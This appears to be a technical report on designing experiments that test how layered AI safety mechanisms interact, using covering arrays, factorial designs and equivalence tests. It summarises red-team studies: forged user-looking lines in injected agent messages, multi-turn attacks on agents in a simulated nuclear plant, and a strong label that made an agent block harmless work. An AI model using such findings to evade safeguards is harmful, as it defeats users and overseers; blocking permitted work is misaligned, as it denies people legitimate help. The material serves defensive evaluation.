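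Suppose the attack success rate is around 20%, with a standard deviation of 3 points between training runs. Testing one trained model on 10,000 attacks gives a standard error of 0.4 points for that model, but about 3 points for the training method. Training four models and testing each on 2,500 attacks reduces the standard error for the method to about 1.6 points. If A is safety training and B is a filter, each trained model provides only one estimate of how much the filter helps, so the precision of the interaction estimate depends mostly on the number of models.

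*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) may show an interaction of this kind. It compares three training runs, each using a different method to restore safe behaviour, all with a safety guardrail in place during training. The run with the highest training reward showed no improvement on new prompts when the testers removed the guardrail. Perhaps that training helped only together with the guardrail. But training reward and safety on new prompts are different measures, and with only one run per method, chance could also explain part of the result.

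The order of the runs matters because conditions change. A provider may update a model without notice, or a human reviewer may get tired. If one arm runs on Monday and another on Friday, testers could mistake such changes for effects of the mechanisms. They should run each input through the four arms in random order within a short period, and clear the system's memory between runs. Some inputs can be used only once, since a reviewer who has seen an attack in one arm may recognise it in the next. Testers should assign each of these inputs to one arm at random, which requires a larger sample.

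### An experiment with message labels

Han (2026), in *The Envelope Layer*, used a two-by-two design to test labels on the messages that AI agents send one another. The weak label named only the channel the message came through. The strong label also warned that the message was untrusted, and the system prompt repeated the warning. The other factor was the attacker's message, which either was unchanged or began with a forged line made to look like it came from the user. The experiment measures how a mechanism interacts with a change in the attack, but the calculation is the same for two mechanisms.

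Han tried each of the four combinations 20 times with five models in each of three agent programs, for 1,200 runs in all. The table gives the share of runs in which the model failed to refuse, though other protections later stopped some of these attacks. The last column is calculated from Han's figures.

| Agent program | Original message, weak → strong label | Forged message, weak → strong label | Additive interaction |
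|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Code | 42% → 13% | 49% → 52% | +32 points |
| OpenClaw | 69% → 28% | 86% → 23% | −22 points |
| Hermes | 72% → 34% | 71% → 52% | +19 points |

Over all the runs, Han reports an interaction odds ratio of 2.10, with a 95% interval from 1.11 to 3.98, so forgery weakened the strong label's effect on average. The opposite happened in OpenClaw, where the strong label helped more against the forged message than against the original. The figures in the last column are uncertain by 16 to 19 points either way if we treat the runs as independent.

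Han ran the four arms one group after another, so changes over time may have affected the comparison. OpenClaw's refusal rate without labels was 39% in an earlier test but 16% when Han repeated it. Han then ran a one-day check that switched between no label and the weak label in random order. The weak label reduced failures to refuse by 10 percentage points in OpenClaw and 17 in Claude Code, compared with 15 and 32 in the separate batches. Neither one-day reduction was statistically significant. The check supports the direction of the weak label's effect more than its size. It did not include strong labels or forged messages, so it cannot confirm the interaction.

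The strong label also made some harmless work harder. When Han asked Claude Code to register a simple calculator tool, the success rate with one of the models fell from 95% without a label to 15% with the strong label. Claude Code's own file-permission check blocked 17 of the 20 runs with the strong label and only one of the 20 without a label. Testers who record only attacks would miss an interaction like this, so they also need to run harmless tasks in all four arms.

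### Showing that an interaction is small

In the invented example, the ratio is exactly 1, the value expected if the two mechanisms work independently. But with 100 different attacks in each arm, the 95% interval runs from 0.32 to 3.1, so the pair might let through anywhere from a third to three times as many attacks as independence predicts. The tester has detected no interaction but has not ruled out a large one. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which deals with the same problem in comparing compressed models with their originals, notes that nothing is detectable in a small enough evaluation.

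Equivalence testing puts the burden of proof on the claim that the interaction is small. The tester first sets a margin, the largest interaction that would not matter in practice. The tester then usually runs two one-sided tests (TOST), one to rule out an interaction above the upper limit and one to rule out an interaction below the lower limit. If the data rule out both at the 5% level, the tester can conclude that the interaction is small. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains that this is the same as checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. Combining TOST with an ordinary test for a difference from zero gives four possible results. The table gives invented examples with a margin of 5 points either way.

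| Estimated interaction | 90% interval | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| +1 | −1 to +3 | −1.4 to +3.4 | Not detected, and shown to be small |
| +3 | +2 to +4 | +1.8 to +4.2 | Detected, and shown to be small |
| +9 | +6 to +12 | +5.4 to +12.6 | Detected, and not shown to be small |
| +2 | −6 to +10 | −7.5 to +11.5 | Undetermined |

The bottom row is the one people most often mistake for "no interaction". Avoiding that result can take a lot of data. To have an 80% chance of showing that the ratio in the example lies between 0.8 and 1.25, a tester would need about 5,800 different attacks in each arm. More than half the uncertainty comes from the arm with both mechanisms, where successes are rarest, so it makes sense to put extra runs there. When an arm has only a handful of successes, these approximate intervals become unreliable and the tester needs exact ones.

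The margin should suit the decision. For two strong mechanisms, a small additive interaction may be arithmetically impossible, so a claim of independence needs a margin on the ratio scale. A developer who only wants to show that adding A does no harm doesn't need to estimate the interaction. They can compare the arm with both mechanisms to the arm with B alone, using a one-sided test against the allowed increase. A margin borrowed from another field may also be unsuitable. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, allows a difference of 10 points between the languages to match its broad difficulty bands, but that margin would be useless for a system with an attack success rate of 5%.

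Testers have to fix the margin before they see the results, because a slightly wider one can reverse the conclusion. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* compared ten pairs of model designs. Five pairs counted as equivalent with a margin of 0.02 on its measure of prediction error, and all ten did with a margin of 0.03. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) avoids the choice by reporting the smallest margin that its data support. This helps readers with different tolerances, but a developer deciding whether to approve a release still has to choose a limit.

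Lakens suggests that psychologists who have no practical basis for a margin should use the smallest effect their study could reliably detect. This would be a poor rule for safety testing, because a developer could get a looser margin by running fewer tests.

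## Choosing which combinations to test

A two-by-two experiment measures one interaction, but the office assistant's ten mechanisms form 45 pairs. Testing all 1,024 on/off configurations would cover every pair, as would testing all 59,049 configurations if each mechanism had three settings. If the company could also apply the ten mechanisms in any sequence, there would be 3,628,800 possible orders even with their settings fixed.

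There are far fewer small combinations. A pair of on/off mechanisms can take four values (both off, both on, or either one on alone), so the 45 pairs give 180 pairwise combinations. The 120 possible groups of three, with eight values each, give 960 three-way combinations. Every configuration contains one value for each pair, so a single test covers 45 of the 180 pairwise combinations, and a short list of tests can cover them all. This is enough to catch most failures only if most failures depend on a few factors, which software engineers have often found to be the case. Testing a configuration here means giving it the company's full set of harmful and harmless tasks.

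### Covering arrays

A covering array of strength *t* is a list of configurations in which, for any *t* factors, every combination of their values appears at least once. At strength 2, five tests are enough for four on/off factors. In the table, 0 means off and 1 means on.

| Test | A | B | C | D |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0111 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1011 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
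| 1101 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1110 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

For A and B, the top row has both off, the next has only B on, the third has only A on, and the last two have both on. Any other two columns also contain all four combinations, because one test turns everything off and each of the others turns off exactly one factor. No test has all four factors on, which is probably the configuration the company wants to release, so the company should add it as a sixth test.

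*Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact minimum number of tests for on/off factors at strength 2. *N* tests are enough for up to C(*N* − 1, ⌈*N*/2⌉) factors, where C(*n*, *r*) is the number of ways to choose *r* items from *n*, and ⌈*N*/2⌉ is half of *N*, rounded up. Five tests are enough for up to four factors, six for up to ten, and seven for up to fifteen. Here is a six-test array for the office assistant.

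| Test | Mechanisms that are on |
|---|---|
| 1 | All ten |
| 2 | Account screening, memory filter, input classifier, system prompt |
| 3 | Account screening, safety training, activation probe, output classifier |
| 4 | Memory filter, safety training, tool permissions, action judge |
| 5 | Input classifier, activation probe, tool permissions, human review |
| 6 | System prompt, output classifier, action judge, human review |

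Each mechanism is on in test 1 and in a different pair of the other five tests. There are ten such pairs, so this works for up to ten mechanisms. Any two mechanisms are both on in test 1, and each is on in some test where the other is off. Together they are on in at most four of tests 2 to 6, so both are off in at least one.

Five of these six configurations have six mechanisms off, so many attacks will succeed in them for reasons unrelated to any particular pair. Serra and colleagues show that swapping "on" and "off" for any factor produces another valid array. If the company swaps all ten, it gets one test with everything off and five tests with six mechanisms on. Those five are closer to the real product, but it again has to add the all-on configuration.

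Covering larger combinations takes more tests. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a tutorial from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives an array of 13 tests that covers all 960 three-way combinations of ten on/off factors. For *n* factors with *v* values each, the number of tests needed to cover every *t*-way combination grows in proportion to *v*ᵗ log *n*. Adding mechanisms therefore adds few tests, but adding settings to each mechanism or covering larger combinations adds many. A control panel with 34 switches has 17 billion possible settings, and 33 tests cover every three-way combination. For a set of nine phone options with three to five values each, covering pairs takes 29 tests, but covering six-way combinations takes 9,168.

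### Building an array and excluding combinations

When factors have several settings, testers usually leave the construction to software that works greedily, which means that each step covers as many new combinations as possible. The AETG method adds one complete test at a time. The IPOG method adds one factor at a time, and Dougherty, Green and Kim (2023), in *Faster Location in Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, outline how this works. For pairs among four on/off factors, the steps are:

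1. List every combination of A and B: 00, 01, 10 and 11.
2. Extend each test with a value for C. The tests 000, 011, 101 and 110 cover all pairs among A, B and C.
3. Extend each test with a value for D, choosing the value that covers more new pairs.
4. Add new tests for any pairs that are still missing.

In this small case, the greedy rule produces one test too many. Suppose that step 3 has produced 0000, 0111 and 1011, and only 110 remains. Turning D off covers two new pairs and turning it on covers only one, so the software turns it off. Two pairs are still missing, C on with D off and C off with D on. They cannot go in the same test, so the array ends up with six tests. If the software had turned D on, the single test 1110 would have covered everything still missing, giving the five-test array above. An extra test is usually acceptable in exchange for a fast method, and NIST also publishes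 tables of ready-made arrays.

Testers need to specify any forbidden combinations before the software builds the array. Suppose the company had trained its activation probe only for the model with safety training. The probe could not then be used with safety training off, which would rule out test 5 of the six-test array. Deleting that test would lose 14 permitted pairs that appear in no other test, such as the input classifier on with the memory filter off. For this reason, Kuhn and colleagues warn against deleting such tests.

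*Avocado* (Richter, Ahmed and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool that turns each rule into a forbidden combination, then looks for others that follow from these. For example, if the action judge requires human review, and human review requires tool permissions, then the judge can't be on with the permissions off. The tool also removes redundant entries, such as a forbidden triple that contains a forbidden pair. It repeats both steps until nothing changes, removes the forbidden combinations from the list of those to test, and generates tests for the rest. Serra and colleagues point out that with forbidden pairs, finding the smallest array becomes NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

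A test can also include a permitted combination without all of its mechanisms running. If account screening turns an attacker away, the action judge has no action to check, even though the record shows both mechanisms as on. Mercan and Yilmaz (2016), in *Towards Unified Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, call this kind of problem a masking effect. Testers can reduce it by including tasks that get past the early checks and by recording which mechanisms examined each task.

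### Fractional factorial designs

A covering array includes every small combination of mechanisms at least once, but does not provide enough information to measure each combination's effect. A fractional factorial design is a list of configurations chosen to measure effects. A full factorial experiment on four mechanisms, A, B, C and D, has 16 configurations. To run only half of them, a tester can code "on" as +1 and "off" as −1, list all eight combinations of A, B and C, and set D to the product ABC.

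| A | B | C | D | A × B | C × D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| − | − | − | − | + | + |
| + | − | − | + | − | − |
| − | + | − | + | − | − |
| + | + | − | − | + | + |
| − | − | + | + | + | + |
| + | − | + | − | − | − |
| − | + | + | − | − | − |
| + | + | + | + | + | + |

To estimate the interaction between A and B, the tester compares the four rows marked plus under A × B with the four marked minus. If the average attack success rates are 12% and 8%, the difference is 4 points, which corresponds to an additive interaction of 8 points, as defined for the two-by-two experiment. But the C × D column is identical, so the 8 points could come from A and B, from C and D, or from both pairs together. Two opposite interactions could also cancel out and leave no difference. This problem is called aliasing, and sending more attacks to the same eight configurations doesn't solve it.

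The same design also cannot tell AC from BD, or AD from BC. Rocke (2025), in *Fractional Factorial Designs*, adds that estimating the average, the four separate effects and these three mixed interactions uses all eight results, leaving none to estimate the error. This matters less if each result is a success rate over hundreds of attacks, because the variation among the attacks can be used to estimate the chance error.

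A design's resolution describes its aliasing. MathWorks' *Fractional Factorial Designs* defines a design of resolution R as one that does not mix an effect of *n* factors with any effect of fewer than R − *n* factors. The eight-run design has resolution IV, so it separates the effects of single mechanisms from two-way interactions but mixes some two-way interactions with one another. These are some of the options for ten mechanisms.

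| Runs | Resolution | What the design separates |
|---:|---|---|
| 16 | III | The ten single effects from one another, but not all of them from two-way interactions |
| 32 | IV | The single effects from all two-way interactions, but not all two-way interactions from one another |
| 128 | V | All ten single effects and all 45 two-way interactions |

Sixteen runs give one average and 15 independent comparisons, far too few for 55 effects, and 32 runs are still too few. Sixty-four would be enough by this count, but the 64-run design for ten factors in NIST's *Tabulated Designs* has only resolution IV. Even with 128 runs, the tester has to assume that three-way interactions are small, because the design mixes some of them with two-way interactions.

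Plackett-Burman designs can screen many factors in very few runs. NIST recommends them for finding large single effects if all interactions are negligible by comparison. They are a poor choice for safety mechanisms that might interfere with one another, because using them means assuming that the interactions the tester is looking for are negligible.

Testing fewer mechanisms takes far fewer runs. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) examined five components of small language models, which have 32 possible combinations. It used a resolution V design with 16 of them and trained each twice with different random seeds, for 32 training runs in total. This design separates the five single effects and all ten two-way interactions from one another, but it cannot separate each two-way interaction from the three-way interaction of the other three components. The company could run a similar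 experiment on the five mechanisms it most expects to interfere with one another, keeping the other five always on.

Keeping the other mechanisms on also makes the results more relevant to the product. In a factorial experiment on all ten mechanisms, the estimated interaction between two of them is an average over many settings of the other eight, and half the mechanisms are off in a typical configuration. A conflict that appears only when everything else is on would hardly change this average.

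### Sampling, leaving out and putting in order

The simplest alternative is to choose configurations at random. A random on/off configuration has a one-in-four chance of containing any given pairwise combination. Six random tests would miss about 32 of the 180 on average, while the six-test array misses none. It takes 19 random tests to bring the expected number missed below one. The gap widens with more settings. For ten factors with four values each, Kuhn and colleagues report that 151 tests can cover every three-way combination, whereas random selection needs more than 900. However, testers can use a random sample to estimate what share of all configurations would fail, which they can't do with a covering array because its configurations are not a representative sample.

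Leave-one-out testing starts with every mechanism on and removes each in turn, while add-one-in testing starts with every mechanism off and adds each in turn. For ten mechanisms, each method takes 11 tests and covers 135 of the 180 possible pairs of on/off settings. Leave-one-out testing never has two mechanisms off together, so it can miss that they back each other up. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied four additions to a coding agent. Two of them run the same validity check, one when the agent chooses to run it and the other whenever the agent tries to finish. Removing either might change little because the other would still run, so leave-one-out testing could make both seem unimportant. Add-one-in testing never has two mechanisms on together, so it cannot reveal a conflict between them.

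The company's earlier list of 22 configurations combines both methods. It contains all 960 three-way combinations of settings as well as all 180 pairs, so it is a covering array of strength 3. The company still can't use it to measure any interaction, because every pair of mechanisms lacks one configuration of its two-by-two experiment. Adding the 45 configurations with exactly two mechanisms off would fix this. Together with the all-on configuration and the ten with one mechanism off, they make 56 configurations, which contain a complete two-by-two experiment for every pair of mechanisms with the other eight on. Each estimate would use only four of the 56 configurations, so the company would need to run many attacks on each configuration.

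In risk-weighted selection, testers start with the configurations that are most likely to occur and would do the most harm. For example, if the input and output classifiers use the same underlying model, one bad update could make both rate everything as harmless, so testers should try the configuration with both off early. But testers choose based on what they already expect, so they may overlook a pair that looks unlikely but causes problems.

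Testers can check for such gaps by counting how many pairwise or three-way combinations their list contains. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compared 295,624 lists of tests for open-source software and found that this kind of coverage validly predicted how well a list detected faults. The evidence comes from ordinary programs, so the relationship may be weaker for AI systems.

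Testing for order effects requires running the mechanisms in different sequences. A sequence covering array is a list of sequences in which any *t* mechanisms appear in every possible order, though others may come between them. Any sequence of the ten mechanisms and its reverse cover both orders of every pair. Covering groups of three takes at least six sequences, because there are 720 ordered combinations and each sequence contains 120 of them. These arrays may miss a failure that happens only when one mechanism comes immediately after another.

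Testers who want to cover both the order of stages and their settings should plan them together. Mercan and Yilmaz give an example of a program in which each required pair of stages appears in some sequence, but no sequence contains a particular group of three. Adding a covering array of settings to each sequence would still miss the combinations that involve all three stages.

### Finding the responsible combination

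A failed test in a covering array shows that something is wrong, but not which combination is responsible. Suppose only 1110 fails in the five-test array, and a single pair of settings causes the failure every time it appears. The passing tests rule out three of the six pairs in 1110, because A and B, A and C, and B and C were each on together in one of them. The remaining possibilities are D off with A on, with B on, or with C on. Two more tests, 1000 and 0100, would identify the right one. If 1000 fails, the cause is A on with D off. If 0100 fails, it is B on with D off, and if both pass, it is C on with D off.

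A locating array makes this follow-up unnecessary because each possible faulty combination would produce a different pattern of failures. Dougherty and colleagues give an example that uses seven tests for pairs among four on/off factors, two more than the covering array needs. The combination with the first and third factors off appears in tests 4 and 5, while the one with the second factor on and the fourth off appears in tests 1 and 2. If only tests 4 and 5 fail, the tester can rule out the second of these combinations.

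The tester has to assume in advance how many combinations are faulty. The array quickly becomes difficult to construct if it has to allow for more than one. With 20 factors of three settings each, there are 1,710 pairwise combinations, and a method that allows for two faulty ones would have to compare more than a trillion pairs of possible explanations. If more combinations are faulty than the tester assumed, the pattern of failures may point to the wrong combination.

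The table compares the strategies for ten on/off mechanisms, assuming that a fault shows up whenever its combination appears.

| Strategy | Size | Finds | Misses |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Every configuration | 1,024 | Any faulty combination of settings | Faults that depend on order |
| Covering array, strength 2 | 6 | Faults that need one or two particular settings | Many faults that need three or more |
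| Covering array, strength 3 | 13 | Faults that need up to three settings | Many faults that need four or more |
| Fractional factorial | 32 | Single effects | Which of several pairs interacts |
| Fractional factorial | 128 | Single effects and two-way interactions | Separate effects of many larger combinations |
| Random sample | Any | The approximate share of configurations that fail | Some rare combinations |
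| Leave-one-out | 11 | What removing each mechanism does to the full system | Mechanisms that back each other up |
| Add-one-in | 11 | What each mechanism does alone | Conflicts between two mechanisms |
| Risk-weighted list | Any | Failures the testers anticipated | Failures nobody expected |
| Sequences, strength 2 | 2 orders | Faults that depend on which of two steps comes earlier | Many faults that involve three steps |
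| Locating array | 7 for four mechanisms | The responsible pair, if there is only one | The correct cause, if there are more faults than assumed |

### When one visit is not enough

That assumption is reasonable for much ordinary software, where a faulty pair of settings crashes the program every time. An AI system may fail only occasionally under the same conditions. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack twice on the same undefended model and compared which harmful requests succeeded. The correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.62, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. So if two configurations fail on different requests, the difference may be due to chance.

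Suppose a faulty pair of mechanisms causes a failure in 5% of attempts, and the failure never happens otherwise. A single attempt would miss it 95% of the time. The tester needs 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, or 299 attempts if the failure rate is 1%.

| Attempts per configuration | Six-test array | Thirteen-test array |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 6 | 13 |
| 59 | 354 | 767 |
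| 299 | 1,794 | 3,887 |

Testers can build an array in which each combination appears in several different configurations, instead of repeating each configuration. This also helps when another mechanism masks a fault in one configuration, because the fault may still appear in another. In the six-test array, half of the 180 pairs appear only once. Dougherty and colleagues define arrays that cover every combination at least λ times. For pairs of on/off factors, such an array needs at least 4λ configurations, so covering each pair ten times would take at least 40.

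In practice, some attacks usually succeed even when no pair is faulty, so the tester has to detect an increase in the success rate. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 8% would require about 1,060 different attacks in each of the two configurations. With a covering array, the tester still would not know what caused the rise. Tests 2 and 3 of the six-test array differ in six mechanisms, and any of these could explain a difference between the two tests' success rates. Even perfectly measured, six rates are not enough to determine ten single effects and 45 interactions.

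A factorial design makes better use of repeated attempts because every attempt contributes to every estimate. Suppose about 20% of attacks succeed on average, and the company wants to estimate the additive interaction between two mechanisms to within 2 percentage points. By the formula for the two-by-two experiment, this takes about 24,600 different attacks in total. The 128-run design can estimate all 45 interactions with the same number, or about 192 attacks per configuration, while 45 separate experiments would need about 1.1 million. About two of the 45 estimates would look statistically significant at the 5% level even if no mechanisms interacted. Reducing the chance variation from safety training requires several trained models, because running more attacks does not affect it.

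Some experiments run each configuration only once. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) did this for 144 configurations of two coding agents and their tasks. Each agent had 72 runs, enough to compare the agents' average performance under varied conditions. But if one configuration gives a surprising result, a single run cannot show whether the configuration or chance caused it.

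For the office assistant, the company could begin with the 13-test array and 59 attempts at each of the most important attacks. This would probably reveal any combination of up to three settings that makes one of those attacks succeed at least 5% of the time, unless another mechanism masks it. The company could then use a 16-run factorial experiment to measure the interactions among the five mechanisms that look most suspicious.

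## Checking whether most failures involve only a few factors

The 13-test array for the office assistant contains every combination of three settings, but at most 2,730 of the 3,360 combinations of four. The array could therefore miss a failure that needs four particular settings, however many attacks the company runs on each configuration. A company that relies on the array assumes such failures are rare. A failure's interaction order is the number of settings that must occur together to cause it, and software engineers have counted it for many real failures.

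Fractional factorial designs rely on a different assumption, that interactions among many mechanisms have little effect on the measured rate. Either assumption can hold without the other. For example, a dangerous action that no rule blocks will run if the action judge times out while human review is off. This failure involves only two factors, but their interaction is as large as it could be.

Conversely, small interactions between pairs of mechanisms can add up to a failure that involves many of them. Suppose every pair adds 0.1 percentage points to the attack success rate when both mechanisms are on, beyond what their separate effects predict. Ten mechanisms form 45 pairs, so the full system would be 4.5 points worse than predicted. If the company counts anything above 3 points as a failure, the failure appears only when at least nine mechanisms are on, so it has an order of nine. An array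 that covers all three-way combinations could miss it unless one of the tests has at least nine mechanisms on.

### Counting the conditions behind software failures

The best-known evidence for the first assumption comes from *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004). Kuhn and his colleagues counted the conditions needed to trigger each failure. For example, if a microwave oven's controller fails only when the power is on high and the time is 20 minutes, the count is two. They analysed 329 error reports from the development of a large NASA system for scientific data and compared the results with earlier studies of other software. The table gives some findings from those earlier studies.

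| Software | Evidence | Share found by testing single settings and pairs | Most conditions needed |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Medical devices | 109 recalls over 15 years | 97% | 4 |
| Mozilla browser and Apache server | Bug reports on early releases | More than 70% | 6 |
| Spacecraft planner: planning flaws | Bugs in a NASA experiment | More than 80% | Not studied |
| Spacecraft planner: engine and interface | Bugs in the same experiment | About half | Not studied |
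| Administrative database | Two known faults on one screen | Both | 2 or fewer |

No failure in the software that Kuhn and colleagues reviewed needed more than six conditions. They suggest covering four-way to six-way combinations when the software has to be dependable.

NIST's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures* lists six studies in which the largest number of factors needed to cause a failure was between four and six, and calls the evidence "certainly not conclusive". A later page, NIST's *Our Research Program*, says that six or fewer factors caused "all, or nearly all" failures in thousands of reports. The results for pairs are much less consistent, with LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* reporting that pairwise testing can identify anywhere from 50% to 97% of faults. The six-test array would therefore be a weak choice even for ordinary software.

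The counts involve some judgement because it was sometimes unclear from the Mozilla and Apache reports whether a condition was necessary or just happened to be present. The researchers made conservative assumptions, so some failures with a high count may have needed fewer conditions than were counted.

Kuhn and colleagues found that failures in released products were easier to trigger than those in development projects, although one might expect testing to have removed the simple failures before release. Some famous failures were also simple. For example, a zero in one database field disabled the USS Yorktown, a US Navy ship, by causing a division by zero that brought down its network.

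### Failures missing from the records

These figures cover only faults that somebody found, and faults that need many conditions are harder to find. Suppose each condition holds in one use out of ten, independently of the others. A fault that needs two conditions appears about once in 100 uses, while one that needs six appears about once in a million. After 10,000 uses, the first will have appeared about 100 times and the second probably not at all. Even if the program contained equal numbers of both kinds, almost all the bug reports would describe two-condition faults. In *Conversations*, a 2008 interview in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, a researcher raises a similar concern about a NIST study, which looked only at known faults and did so in retrospect.

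Incomplete reports add to the problem. The medical device study began with 342 recalls, but only 109 had enough information to count the conditions. Of those, 106 (97%) needed one or two. The share for all 342 could be anywhere from 31% to 99%, depending on how many of the other 233 were equally simple. Neither extreme is likely, but complicated failures may well be harder to describe, so 97% could be too high.

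Researchers can avoid this bias by planting faults, as one of the six studies on NIST's list did in part of an aircraft collision-avoidance system. But then the result depends on which faults they plant. A better check is to test every configuration of a real program and see whether a small sample of those tests would have found the same faults. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that in multiple studies, tests covering four-way to six-way combinations found every fault that exhaustive testing found.

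In *Test them all, is it worth it?* (2017), Halin and colleagues tested all of the more than 26,000 configurations of one version of JHipster, an open-source tool for building web applications. Because they then knew the full set of faults, they could measure how many of them each sampling method found, instead of only comparing the methods with one another. A sample of 126 configurations was enough to find every fault, making it roughly 200 times as efficient as exhaustive testing, which found about one distinct fault per 5,000 configurations.

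This supports sampling, but they could confirm that 126 configurations were enough only because they had tested the rest, which a developer who stops at 126 won't have done. The ranking of sampling methods also varies between studies, so the method that works best for JHipster may not be best elsewhere. Halin and colleagues recommend first building test infrastructure that can run any configuration, and then choosing a sample. This advice also applies to the office assistant, because a company that can't switch off its activation probe without breaking something else will end up testing whichever configurations are convenient.

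### Why AI systems may differ

The structure of ordinary programs may explain why failures tend to involve only a few factors. Slides from NASA (2012) describe a device that fails when the altitude setting is zero and the flow is below 2.2 litres per minute. The program first checks the altitude, then checks the flow inside that branch, and reaches the faulty code only if both conditions hold. A failure that depends on six factors would typically require six such conditions to hold, and programmers don't often nest checks that deeply.

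Much of an AI system's software works this way, including its permissions, time-outs and rules for passing cases to a reviewer. The evidence from software should apply fairly well to faults in those parts. A neural network combines many features of its input in successive layers of arithmetic rather than working through a comparable list of checks, so a refusal might depend slightly on every part of the prompt.

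Layered protection also raises the order of some failures by design. If any one of four mechanisms can stop an attack, the attack succeeds only when all four are off, so that failure has an order of four. The layers are working as intended in this case, so the company should count such failures separately from those in which one mechanism disrupts another. Otherwise, a system with good backups could appear to violate the low-order assumption even though none of its mechanisms conflict.

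Early work on combinatorial testing of neural networks usually borrowed software testing's assumption that most failures involve only a few factors, without checking it. In *Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018) treated each neuron as a factor that could be active or inactive. They generated inputs to cover pairs of neuron states in two small networks that classify handwritten digits. Their method found errors near images for which random testing had found none, but the comparison favours their method because they had first removed every image on which random testing succeeded.

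In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) looked at pairs of image features, such as the digit and the density of its ink. They trained a network on upright digits and tested it on rotated ones. When the digits were rotated 45 degrees, the network correctly read 49% of the images whose feature pairs had all appeared in the upright data, but only 18% of those with a new pair. New pairs were clearly useful for finding difficult images. The experiment did not establish that pairs are sufficient, since the researchers chose pairs partly because two of their four features appeared in most larger combinations.

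In *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage*, Katragadda, Cody and colleagues (2023) considered combinations of up to six factors when choosing which data to label, reasoning that most software failures involve six or fewer. This failure pattern is evidence about programs rather than trained models.

### Predicting large combinations from small ones

Evidence on the second assumption, that large interactions are uncommon, comes from *System Regularities in Design of Experiments and Their Application* (Li, 2006), which analysed 113 data sets from published factorial experiments to measure regularities in single-factor effects and interactions. Such results help experimenters decide which effects they can leave mixed together, but they also have to consider the number of possible interactions. If half of all single effects, a tenth of two-way interactions and a twentieth of three-way interactions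 matter, ten mechanisms would have about five important single effects, four or five important pairs and, because there are 120 possible groups of three, six important groups of three.

More recent work tests directly whether small combinations predict larger ones. *TESTIFAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) describes a method for testing classifiers on inputs altered in several ways at once, such as by changes in blur, contrast and scale. Suppose a model classifies 90% of images correctly after a change in contrast, 80% after a change in scale and 70% after blurring. If the changes act independently, multiplying these rates predicts 50.4% for all three changes together. Testers can check the independence assumption on pairs before relying on it for larger combinations.

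When the changes are not independent, TestifAI learns the pattern from data:

1. The tester chooses three changes, each with six levels from none to severe, which gives 216 combinations.
2. The software tests the unchanged inputs, the 15 cases with one change and the 75 with two.
3. It trains a random forest, a statistical model made of many decision trees, on those results.
4. The forest predicts the model's accuracy for the remaining 125 combinations, which have all three changes.

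Arif and colleagues tried this on four image classifiers and one language classifier, and ran all 216 combinations to check the predictions. More than 90% of the predictions were off by no more than 10 percentage points. This count includes the 91 combinations they used to train the forest, so up to about one in six of the others could have had a larger error. They had also used some three-change results to tune the forest. In a larger experiment with four changes, adding some three-change results to the training data improved the predictions. They recommend doing this whenever testers suspect that a model responds to larger combinations in ways that pairs don't reveal.

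These results are encouraging for average accuracy, where an error of a few points may not matter. They are much less useful for the office assistant, whose attack success rate has to stay below 1%. A prediction of 1% that could be wrong by 5 points would not help the company decide whether the assistant meets that limit. Arif and colleagues also varied only the inputs, as did the earlier studies of neural networks, so none of these experiments switched a safety mechanism on or off.

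### The same guardrails around different models

*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) did vary safety mechanisms. It simulated a nuclear power plant's control room operated by five AI agents, all running on the same language model. An attacker sent the agents messages over several turns and succeeded if the plant lost a critical safety function, such as cooling the reactor core. The defences included ten optional guardrails, such as a check on who sent a message and a rule that two agents must agree on important actions. Lee and colleagues ran the simulation with all ten guardrails off and with all ten on.

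On average, the guardrails lowered the attack success rate from 27.1% to 20.2% with GPT-5.4-mini, but the rate rose from 36.4% to 38.5% with Claude Haiku 4.5. Each average covers four conditions, with about 72 attack sessions per condition. The four conditions varied whether the plant was running normally or leaking coolant, and whether a safety adviser (another agent running on the same model) was present.

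| Plant and adviser | GPT-5.4-mini, guardrails off → on | Claude Haiku 4.5, guardrails off → on |
|---|---:|---:|
| Normal, adviser present | 18.1% → 1.4% | 33.3% → 43.1% |
| Normal, no adviser | 26.4% → 20.8% | 38.2% → 33.3% |
| Leak, adviser present | 40.3% → 29.2% | 33.3% → 33.3% |
| Leak, no adviser | 23.6% → 29.2% | 40.8% → 44.4% |

The averages alone are weak evidence that the guardrails affect the two models differently. The two changes differ by 9 points, and the 95% interval for that difference runs from about −1.5 to 19.5 if we treat the sessions as independent. Lee and colleagues used a single random seed and generated new attacks for each model, so some of the difference may come from the attacks. They caution that the largest differences need confirmation with more seeds.

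The individual rows suggest that the guardrails' effect depends on both the model and the adviser. Without the adviser, the guardrails changed each model's average by less than one point. With the adviser, adding the guardrails lowered the rate by 14 points for GPT-5.4-mini and raised it by 5 for Claude Haiku. If this pattern is real, it is a three-way interaction, which an experiment varying only two of the factors could not reveal. The estimated interaction is about 20 points, plus or minus about 21, so it could be due to chance.

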